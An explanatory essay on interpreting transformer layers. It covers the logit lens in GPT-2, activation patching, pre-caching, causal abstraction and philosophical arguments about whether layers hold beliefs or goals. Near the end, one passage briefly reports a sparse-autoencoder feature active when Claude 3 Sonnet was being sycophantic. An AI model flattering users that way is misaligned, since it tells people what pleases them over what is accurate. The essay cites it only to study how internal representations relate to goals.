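# Do a transformer's intermediate layers compute an answer? What reading them through the output layer can and cannot show

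## How a language model's output head can be applied to its earlier layers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and make their prediction from the output of the last one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the earlier layers contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

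The logit lens is one of the simplest tools for interpreting language models. It takes the step that turns the last layer's result into a prediction and applies it, unchanged, to the result of an earlier layer. This produces a ranked list of words for each layer, which researchers have often reported as what the model "thinks" at that depth. Judging that description requires some knowledge of how the model works.

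### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model discussed in most of what follows, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version has 48 layers.

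The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. This is the token's embedding, and in the largest GPT-2 it is 1,600 numbers long. Each layer then reads the vectors and adds an update to every one of them. Part of the update comes from attention, which lets a position in the text draw on the vectors at earlier positions (never at later ones). The rest comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each position's vector separately. The vector that stands at a position after a given layer is the hidden state there. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ the update that layer $\ell$ computes, then

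$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell .$$

Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so a hidden state is the embedding plus every update so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Information that one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. They also found that embeddings and output scores mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free for layers to store anything else.

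Each layer adds an update that depends on the sum so far, so changing the hidden state at layer 5 would change what layers 6, 7 and 8 add. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, makes this point against the common habit of treating the stream as if early contributions simply carried through to the end.

After the last layer comes the output head, which has two parts. A normalisation step brings the vector to a standard scale. Then the unembedding matrix, written $W_U$, turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and each row is a direction in the same space as the hidden states; a token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector, so it is high when the vector points far along that token's direction. The scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one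 and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens. It does stretch the gaps, so that a lead of two or three points in the logits becomes a large lead in probability.

The model does all this at every position at once, so a prompt of ten tokens produces ten predictions, each for the token that follows its position. To generate new text, the program running the model uses only the last prediction. It picks a token from that probability distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

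### The logit lens

Every hidden state at a position has the same length as the last one, so it will fit into the output head. The logit lens does exactly this. For any layer $\ell$,

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. At an earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the earlier-layer reading this way. Applying the formula requires no training or labelled examples.

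For example, suppose a toy model has two-number hidden states, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalisation. The token directions are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". After layer 1, the hidden state is (0.2, 0.5). Its dot product with each direction gives that token's logit: 0.2 for "Paris", 0.5 for "Rome" and −0.7 for "the". The later layers together add (1.8, −0.5), so the final hidden state is (2.0, 0.0).

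| | Hidden state | Paris | Rome | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits after layer 1 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Probabilities after layer 1 | | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Logits after the last layer | (2.0, 0.0) | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Probabilities after the last layer | | 87% | 12% | 2% |

(The percentages are rounded.) After layer 1, the state has a larger component along Rome's direction than along Paris's, and the later layers reverse that. This doesn't show that the model first thought of Rome and then changed its mind. The model also doesn't compute the 49% for layer 1 during its own run, where it applies the output head only once, to the final state (2.0, 0.0). Someone got the 49% by copying out the layer 1 state and applying the output head to it separately.

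Researchers usually lay out the results from a real model as a grid, with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer, or the other way round, and print the top token in each cell. In an example from Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page of teaching material, the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", and the top token changes across the layers from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". Such grids appeal to people because the changing tokens can look like someone narrowing down an answer.

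### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The method got its name from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. He ran the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every second layer.

In the earliest layers, the top token often had no visible connection to the text ("Garland", for example). The next layers generally gave tokens that at least suited the sentence's grammar or register, and later layers settled on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Some positions skipped one of these phases. After "an aut", for instance, the lens first gave "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then a comma, where the real text has "billion". The layers therefore converge on the model's own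 output, even when that output is wrong.

The top token is only one of 50,257 candidates, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank at each layer of the token that the model finally ranked first. By the middle of the network, that token usually ranked high, even when another token was still first. He took this to mean that the model has a pretty good guess by then, which the later layers refine.

He was more surprised by how quickly the input token disappeared from the readout. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so applying the lens to an embedding, before any layer has run, gives back more or less the input token. He had expected the readouts to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. But the readout after the first layer was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard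 measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Commenters on the post objected to the measure. KL divergence is not a true distance, since the divergence of A from B can differ from that of B from A, and plotting it only against the final output exaggerated the jump. In an addendum, nostalgebraist also measured divergence from the input. There was still a quick drop after the first layer, but it was much smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, which is high in a list of fifty thousand. The input token had therefore "vanished" only from the top of the list, which does not mean the model had lost information about it.

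Not all transformers behave this way. Belrose and colleagues later found that in BLOOM and the smallest version of OPT, the top token under the lens was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

A few months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried essentially the same technique on BERT in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. BERT is a different type of transformer, trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. They fed complete sentences to several models and applied each model's output layer to all of its hidden layers. In most of the models, the intermediate layers reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens, though the larger of the two standard BERT models was an exception. In one example, layers 8 and 9 of 12 returned the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" exactly, but layer 12, the only one whose states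 the output layer had been trained on, turned "bittersweet" into "sadseet".

The GPT-2 result looks like the opposite of this one, in part because the two models are trained on different tasks. BERT learns to predict the token at the position it is reading, while GPT-2 learns to predict the next token. When a sentence has no masked tokens, BERT's input and correct output are the same at each position, so the lens cannot distinguish a layer that has kept the input from one that has already computed the output. GPT-2 is the better test case because its input token and correct output usually differ.

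### The "plasma" case

One of nostalgebraist's smaller examples shows better than the long passage what a reading can miss. He gave GPT-2 a text that first explains that when people say "plasma" they mean a state of matter, and then starts a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". The next word should be "plasma" again. Since "when people say" is repeated verbatim, continuing the repetition would be enough to predict it.

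GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but under the lens the word ranked far down at that position until the very last layers. Anyone who looked only at the top tokens two thirds of the way through the layers would have concluded that the model had not detected the repetition.

In the column above the first "plasma", however, nostalgebraist found that the token kept a strikingly high rank through the layers. He guessed that the model preserves rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. But he noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 passage were not so well preserved, even though the same explanation should apply to them.

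Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues describe in later work, may explain the copying. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They need at least two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record at each position which token came before. If something like this happened in the plasma text, the word would not appear at the last position until the copying head had written it there, so we would expect it to appear late. But Elhage and colleagues studied models with one and two layers and no MLPs, and neither work tested whether induction heads explain the copying in the 48-layer GPT-2.

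The example supports nostalgebraist's caveat that his method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". He called it a lens because it is one way of extracting information from the hidden states, and he expected them to hold other information that scores over tokens would not reveal.

### What GPT "believes"

Elsewhere in the post he was less guarded, writing that the lens focuses on what GPT "believes" after each step of processing (the quotation marks are his). Others have since kept the quotation marks, dropped them or chosen a different word. Northeastern University's page refers to what the model "knows" at a layer, also in quotation marks. *Lenses*, a chapter of course notes by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), describes tracking how the model's understanding evolves, without quotation marks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the lens reveals "the current belief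 of the model" and cautions only that it may be noisy in early layers.

Researchers who use the lens as evidence tend to make more limited claims about what it shows. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, treats the readings as a sign that content is decodable, meaning that a procedure can recover it from the hidden state, but not as direct evidence that the content causes anything. Lincroft and colleagues tell beginners that the lens shows what the model would predict if it had to make its prediction at that layer. They add that this is neither what the model will output nor what it uses internally.

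Even the conditional fits some readings badly. In one of their own examples, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the state at the token "Tower" after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. These are poor predictions of the next word, since people seldom write "the Eiffel Tower France", but they capture what the phrase refers to quite well. Saying that the model "believes" France at that point could mean that it predicts "France" as the next word, or that it has computed the tower's location, or it could be only a figure of speech for the formula ranking that token first. The 2020 grids for GPT-2 can be interpreted in the same three ways.

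## What it could mean for a layer to compute an answer

Suppose a model continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "eight". The claim that layer 20 computes the answer could mean at least four things, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | On this prompt | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer is decodable from the hidden state | A readout (any procedure that turns a hidden state into something a person can read) returns "eight" | Apply the readout to many prompts and count how often it returns the model's eventual output |
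| The state holds a provisional answer | The state contains a candidate, such as "six", that later layers can keep or revise | Replace the candidate and see how the later layers and the output respond |
| The state holds an intermediate result | The state contains "spider", which the model uses to get to "eight" | Replace "spider" with "ant" and see whether the output changes to "six" |
| The layer performs a step in a process that ends in the answer | The layer's update contributes to the output "eight" | Remove the update and see whether the output changes |

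### Which claims imply which

A decodable answer is the easiest of these to find, but it is the least informative about the model, because the readout can supply knowledge that the hidden state lacks. If the state contains "spider" but no number, a readout trained on animals and their leg counts would still return "eight". In the extreme case, the readout could be the model's own remaining layers, applied to layer 1's output at all positions. This would recover the final answer every time, but it would not show that layer 1 had computed it.

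A state can also hold a provisional answer or an intermediate result when the final answer is not decodable. For example, a readout may show the wrong provisional answer "six" and no trace of "eight", or the state may contain "spider" before any layer has produced a number. A model may also reach the answer without an intermediate result. The words "legs" and "webs" may occur near "eight" so often in the training text that the model gets "eight" directly from those words, without representing the spider.

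Provisional answers are harder to test than the table suggests because, by definition, later layers may override them. If someone replaces "six" with "ten" and the model still outputs "eight", the later layers may have corrected the replacement, or they may never have used the provisional answer. To tell which, we would have to check whether the replacement changed the later layers' updates.

Decodability, provisional answers and intermediate results all concern what a hidden state contains, whereas a step is something a layer does. If the state after layer 20 contains "spider" and the model uses it, some layer performed the step of writing it. That could have been layer 12, since the residual stream carries earlier updates forward, so finding "spider" after layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 did anything with it.

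Nearly every layer performs some step towards the answer. Every layer's update enters the residual stream, so removing a layer will almost always change the logits at least slightly. Even a layer that only raised the scores of all number words, or only detected that the text is in English, would count. Saying that a layer performs a step becomes informative when the step is specified, for example that layer 20 turns "spider" into "eight".

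### A task with known intermediate results

Researchers have intervened on the spider prompt with a newer readout, the Jacobian lens, but nobody knows in advance which route a trained model takes to "eight". Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used an arithmetic task with a known intermediate result. Their model multiplies one number by a second and adds 1, then multiplies the result by a third and adds 1 again, with all numbers wrapping around at 50. Given 3, 7 and 4, the first step yields the intermediate result, 22, and the second yields 89, which wraps to 39.

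The model was a three-layer GPT-2-style transformer. It processed six extra positions between the question and the answer, which let it do more computation without writing any text. The logit lens recovered the intermediate result at all six, with a mean probability between 0.36 and 0.71 depending on the position.

Liang and Pan then ran the model with a wrong second number and copied in hidden states from a correct run (activation patching). Copying the state at the marker just before the extra positions could restore accuracy completely. The first extra position restored about 80% and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, but later positions restored nothing, even though the number could be decoded there too.

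The model may still have used the later copies. In a separate test, Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one of these sources, and any one of the first four extra positions was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth positions apparently held a usable copy, but replacing it probably had no effect because the wrong value was still available elsewhere. When a model may have stored content several times, a failed replacement is weak evidence that the content is unused.

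When the chain had four or more steps, the researchers could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results. Finding one intermediate result therefore doesn't show that the model worked through the whole chain.

### Which position the answer is for

On the spider prompt, the token after "webs" is "is", so "eight" would be a wrong prediction at "webs". But attention lets the next position read the state at "webs", which might contain "spider" or even "eight" for use there. Through the logit lens, either would look like a wrong prediction of the next token. This may also be why "France" ranked first at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower example.

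In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations for why hidden states contain information that helps later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to also be useful later.

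Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because of the way it adjusts the weights. The model has a loss at every position, which measures how badly it predicted the next token there, and training lowers the total. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

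The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at one position for its effect on later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms in a method they called myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but training never shapes those states to help later predictions. The myopia gap is how much higher a myopic model's loss is than an ordinary model's, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

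They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. Each position receives a random number $x$ and a switch. The model has to return $x$ when the switch is off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer. It's much easier to compute one sine at each position and add them up later, even though a position's sine doesn't help with its own prediction.

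When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003. The myopic model had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model still pre-cached when the switch was on only 1% of the time, even though about 90% of the sines were never needed at that rate. Simple linear readouts recovered each position's sine from its state after the first layer.

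The result for ordinary text was quite different. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model that could not read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text without any training to prepare for later tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

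A small myopia gap shows that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still do a lot of it. To test for this, another model was trained using earlier states from the finished ordinary model, and was optimized at each position only to predict the next token. Its loss was just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was sacrificing very little accuracy at each position to help with later ones.

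The gap grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. The myopic versions were fine-tuned from existing models rather than trained from scratch, so they may have inherited some pre-cached features. Even the largest model is small by current standards, and 64-token passages leave little room for planning far ahead.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the hidden states into codes and measured how much information these carried about later tokens. The results depended on the task. On one task the information was mostly about the next few tokens, but on another, which required looking further ahead, it remained high for later tokens. This method can show how far ahead the information reaches, but it cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because both leave information about future tokens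 in the state.

Any claim about an answer at a layer should therefore name the position of the hidden state and the position whose output that state is supposed to affect. On the spider prompt, these positions could be "webs" and "is".

### Can a rock compute anything?

The claim that a hidden state contains "spider" depends on how we translate its numbers into words. If any translation is allowed, almost any state can be said to contain almost anything. Philosophers faced the same problem when debating whether the brain is a computer.

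Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Suppose the machine alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so each of the seven minutes covers a different set of physical states. We label the sets from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the others "B". Under these labels, the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would.

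In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar argument about the wall behind him. He said it was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in its molecules matched the program's structure. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations, could probably rule out the wall. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because nothing is a symbol or a computation until an observer interprets it as one.

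Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only a trace, the states a machine passes through on a single run, and that implementing the machine requires more. The rock must move from A to B reliably, so that it would still have done so if its surroundings had been slightly different. The match must also cover states that did not come up on this run. If C leads to D under the machine's rules, there must be a physical state for each, and the state for C must lead to the state for D whenever it occurs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, later defended the weaker conclusion that every open system implements the trace of such a machine over a limited time.

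A logit lens grid for one prompt is also a trace. In the Miles Davis example, we can match the layers to a story about narrowing down an instrument. Whether the model implements that story depends on what it would have done if its intermediate states had been different, such as whether replacing "horn" with the corresponding content for strings would have changed the output from "trumpet" to "guitar".

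Chalmers found that reliability and counterfactuals alone did not solve the problem. A device could always output zero but keep a record of every input it has received. A machine that tests whether numbers are prime could also always output zero. Because the device's record distinguishes every sequence of inputs, we can label each possible record with the state the prime tester would be in after those inputs. With these labels and one minor addition to the device, it satisfies all the counterfactual conditions for being a prime tester, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

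Chalmers's remedy was to describe each state of a computation as made up of many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each must change as the computation requires, given the others. Very few physical systems meet these conditions for a complex computation.

### The same problem in neural networks

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply this debate to neural networks. In their account, a network implements an algorithm if there is a translation under which interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm:

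$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ maps the network's states to the algorithm's.

In one of their examples, a small network decides whether two pairs of numbers are either both equal or both unequal. The algorithm first checks whether $x_1 = x_2$, then whether $x_3 = x_4$, and finally compares the two results. No single unit stores the result of the first check. But one unit computes $x_1 - x_2$ and another computes $x_2 - x_1$, both with negative values set to zero, so the two units are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$. If we replace their values with those from an input where the check comes out differently, the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The translation is simple enough that the network clearly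 does the checking. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser limits on translations may allow too many claims about what a network represents.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, a suitable translation exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. Three of the assumptions are fairly technical: the possible inputs are countable; for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that would produce it; and the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. The other two are that different inputs always lead to different hidden states and that the network solves the task.

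Roughly, this works because the hidden state identifies the input if no two inputs share a state. An unrestricted translation can then turn that state into whatever values the algorithm would have at that stage. If every output can also be produced by some hidden state, the translation can turn a changed value back into a state that makes the network output what the algorithm requires. This resembles Chalmers's device, where recording every input and producing the right outputs was enough to imitate any machine.

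The theorem shows only that a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one could be learned from data. In their task, a model has to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. They trained translations so that swapping the "order" part of the hidden state between two sentences would change the output as the algorithm predicts, and measured how often this happened on new sentences.

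With a flexible, non-linear translation, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the translation had evidently learned the task itself. Two of the four model sizes could not do the task even after full training. The theorem doesn't cover the random-weight models, since it assumes a network that solves the task.

Translations limited to linear maps gave more plausible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their success rose with the model's ability during training and was nearly perfect only at the end. But they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

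The flexible translation did fail one important test, with a low success rate on sentences containing names that were absent from its training sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis. They don't think it settles the matter, though, because their translations did work on new sentences with familiar names. They also have no principled rule for how flexible a translation may be. Limiting it to linear maps risks missing content that the network stores in other ways, and removing the limit makes success meaningless.

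Unlike these translations, the logit lens involves no training, so it can't learn the task from examples. That makes a positive result more convincing, but a negative result is less convincing because the lens can miss a great deal. *interpreting GPT* describes an imaginary model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the hidden state at every layer. The rotation would lose no information, and a trained linear map could undo it, but the lens would return nonsense.

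### What a claim about a layer has to specify

To make a substantial claim about a layer, we need to name the position, the content and the output that the content is supposed to affect. We also need to choose the type of readout before looking at the results and check how much the readout can do by itself, for instance by fitting it to the same network with random weights. We should then use the claim to predict what changing the content will do, on prompts not used to fit the readout.

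For the spider prompt, such a claim might be that a linear readout fitted on other prompts recovers "spider" from the state at "webs" after layer 20, and that replacing "spider" with "ant" in that state changes the prediction at "is" from "eight" to "six". To conclude that layer 20 itself computed "spider", we would also have to show that "spider" was missing from the state after layer 19 and that removing layer 20's update makes it disappear.

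Even if the replacement succeeded, we couldn't be sure whether the state held the animal or just its number of legs. We could test this by making the same replacement in a prompt that asks for the class of the animal that spins webs, where a spider should lead to "arachnids" and an ant to "insects". If the replacement changed the number of legs but not the class, the state held something closer to "eight-legged" than to "spider".

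## Whether layers or hidden states have goals

People who study intermediate layers often describe what the layers aim to do as well as what they contain. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist writes that GPT "has a deadline", because it has to turn each input token into a prediction before it runs out of layers. He also writes that a model will "try to" spread a computation over as many layers as possible. The remark about spreading can be explained without assuming that the model tries to do anything. Transformers usually learn under a penalty on large weights, and several small changes incur a smaller penalty than one large change, so training tends to produce models that spread the work out. The claim that a layer aims at the answer is harder to explain this way.

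### The argument against goals in a hidden state

There is a short argument that hidden states cannot have goals. Having a goal requires adjusting means to an end. A hidden state doesn't adjust anything, because it is a vector, and the input and the earlier layers fix its values.

The first premise is that something with a goal changes its means to the same end as circumstances change. For example, someone who wants to catch a train will walk if there is plenty of time and run if there isn't. People keep their goals while they are asleep, so the premise should require only that the means would change if the circumstances did.

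Having a goal doesn't have to involve a mind. Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as a room temperature of 70 degrees, although it may have no desires in the ordinary sense. A thermostat adjusts means to an end in a minimal way, turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Some philosophers would find this standard far too generous. But a hidden state doesn't meet even this one, because it is like the position of the thermostat's dial. Turning the dial to 75 changes what the thermostat does, but the dial doesn't have the goal of warming the room.

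A hidden state has no goals because it does not respond to anything. Layer 21 reads the state after layer 20, computes an update and adds it, but the state itself performs none of these steps. The fact that something else determines the state is not enough to rule out goals. The input and the weights also determine the model's final probabilities, just as the room and the wiring determine what the thermostat does, so the same reasoning would rule out goals for the whole model.

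So the conclusion holds for hidden states, but it does not carry over to layers, because a layer responds to its input by adding different updates to different states.

That still isn't enough for a goal, since a calculator's square-root key also gives different outputs for different inputs. To test whether layer 20 adjusts means to an end, we could disturb the state before it in several ways that each call for a different correction, and check whether the layer's update always brings the state back towards "eight". The layer would have a goal in the thermostat's sense if it passed this test, but not if it made the same push towards number words whatever we did to the state.

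### What training gives a layer

Standard training scores only the model's final predictions, and changes each layer's weights in the direction that lowers $L$, the total loss over all positions. For layer $\ell$, with weights $\theta_\ell$ and hidden states $h_{\ell,i}$ at positions $i$, the training signal is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_\ell} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell,i}} \, \frac{\partial h_{\ell,i}}{\partial \theta_\ell}.$$

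The last factor measures how the layer's weights affect its own hidden states. The factor before it measures how those states affect the final losses, which depends on everything the later layers do with them. Nothing in the formula compares the state after layer $\ell$ with the correct answer.

Training can therefore reward a layer for moving the state away from the answer, at least as the logit lens displays it. In the toy model from the first section, the state after layer 1 had a Paris component of 0.2 and a Rome component of 0.5, so the lens ranked "Rome" first. Suppose layer 2 is the last layer, and it removes the Rome component and adds twice its value to the Paris component. The final state is then (1.2, 0), and the model outputs "Paris".

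Adding 0.1 to the Paris component after layer 1 raises the final Paris logit by 0.1, while adding 0.1 to the Rome component raises it by 0.2. If "Paris" is correct, the training signal for layer 1 would therefore point twice as strongly along Rome's direction as along Paris's. Layer 1 supplies the input that layer 2 uses to produce the answer, so it would be a mistake to say that layer 1 aims at "Rome", or that it aims at "Paris" and misses.

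Philosophers of biology would call this contribution a function. In his 1973 paper "Functions", Larry Wright argued that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only the pumping is a function. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) gives a more historical account, in which an item's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why they were copied. Such accounts are called selected-effects theories.

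Wright's version fits a trained layer quite well, since the effect of such weights on the loss explains why the layer has them. Millikan's fits less neatly, because training makes small changes to a single set of weights rather than copying successful layers and discarding the others. But each change happens because it should lower the loss, so effects on the loss still explain the resulting weights.

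A function is more than an effect, because we can distinguish it from side effects and say when it fails. In the toy model, the "Rome" readout after layer 1 is a side effect, like the heart's thumping. But a part can have a function without having a goal. A heart valve has the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards, but if it leaks, it does nothing to find another way of stopping the backflow.

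We also can't infer a layer's function from the training objective. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, criticise a similar inference, that a language model cannot know anything because it only learns to predict text. They reply that evolution maximises genetic fitness, yet it produced people who track the truth at least some of the time, as a by-product. By the same reasoning, although the whole model learned to predict the next token, one of its layers may have the function of matching brackets or recording which name came first.

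### Can a part of a mind have beliefs?

Someone could accept all of this and still find it useful to talk as if layers had beliefs and goals. The best-known defence of such talk is Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. We do this with a chess computer when we predict that it will protect its queen. Dennett argues that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, nothing more is needed for the system to have beliefs.

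Dennett also applied this to the parts of a mind. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he defended explaining an intelligent system as a team of simpler agents, each made up of still simpler ones, until the agents are so simple that a machine could replace them. On this view, it is acceptable in principle to say that a layer "looks for" the subject of a sentence, as long as we can eventually replace the phrase with a description of attention heads and vectors.

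Max Bennett and Peter Hacker rejected this way of talking in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They argued that words such as "believes" and "decides" apply to a whole animal or person, and they called applying them to a part, such as the brain, the mereological fallacy. They argued this because we learn these words, and justify using them, by what creatures say and do. A person can show that she believes it is raining by taking an umbrella, but her hippocampus cannot behave in any such way. Bennett and Hacker therefore consider "the brain believes" senseless, not merely false. Dennett replied that the parts can have simpler, partial versions of what the whole has, and that neuroscientists who describe them this way make real discoveries.

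Bennett and Hacker's objection carries over to layers, whose only behaviour is to add one vector to another. They would presumably also object to saying that a language model believes things. But their objection rests on how we ordinarily use words, and scientists often extend ordinary words to new cases. Dennett's standard is more useful here because it requires such descriptions to make predictions, which could turn out wrong.

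### What "layer 20 believes Rome" predicts

Suppose we ask a model where the Colosseum is, and the logit lens ranks "Rome" first after layer 20. If "layer 20 believes Rome" only restates that ranking, it gives us no new predictions.

It isn't clear what the belief would be, because a ranked list of tokens gives us concepts at most. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as Rome, from propositions, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome, and both from attitudes, such as believing or wanting a proposition to be true. In his example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". As with "France" in the Eiffel Tower example, the proposition could be about the building or about the next token. Only a belief about the building should affect the answer if we then ask what language people speak around the Colosseum.

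Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when we reword a sentence and reversing when we negate it. It should be uniform, meaning that the same decoding method works across different subjects. Finally, the model should use the representation to produce its output.

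Accuracy alone is too weak as evidence of belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to tell true sentences from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, but not a belief about whether they were true.

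These standards give "believes" some predictive content, but they support attributing beliefs to the model rather than to a layer. The use standard, for instance, concerns what the model does with the representation, which mostly happens after layer 20. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes for truth worked better at later layers as the sentences became more logically complex. One possible explanation is that the model evaluates "A" and "B" first and "A and B" afterwards. If so, the beliefs that have to cohere are in different layers, and no single layer has enough of them to count as a believer.

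Describing individual layers as having beliefs works even less well when their readouts disagree. If the lens gives "Rome" after layer 20 and "Paris" after layer 30, we can say that the readout changed between those layers. Adding that one layer believes Rome and the other believes Paris doesn't help us predict anything more.

### Having a goal and representing one

A hidden state can represent a goal without having it, and the model that produces the state may not have the goal either. For example, to predict what a burglar in a story will do next, a model needs some representation of what the burglar wants.

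Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many separate units, researchers found a unit that was active when Claude 3 Sonnet was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this unit need not be a concept of sycophancy, let alone a goal of being sycophantic, because one can flatter people without having the concept.

To tell whether a represented goal is the system's own, we have to look at what the representation does. Chalmers's principle for desire is roughly that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Probes don't test this. A probe can find a representation of war, but the model could contain that representation because it believes a war has started or because it wants to start one.

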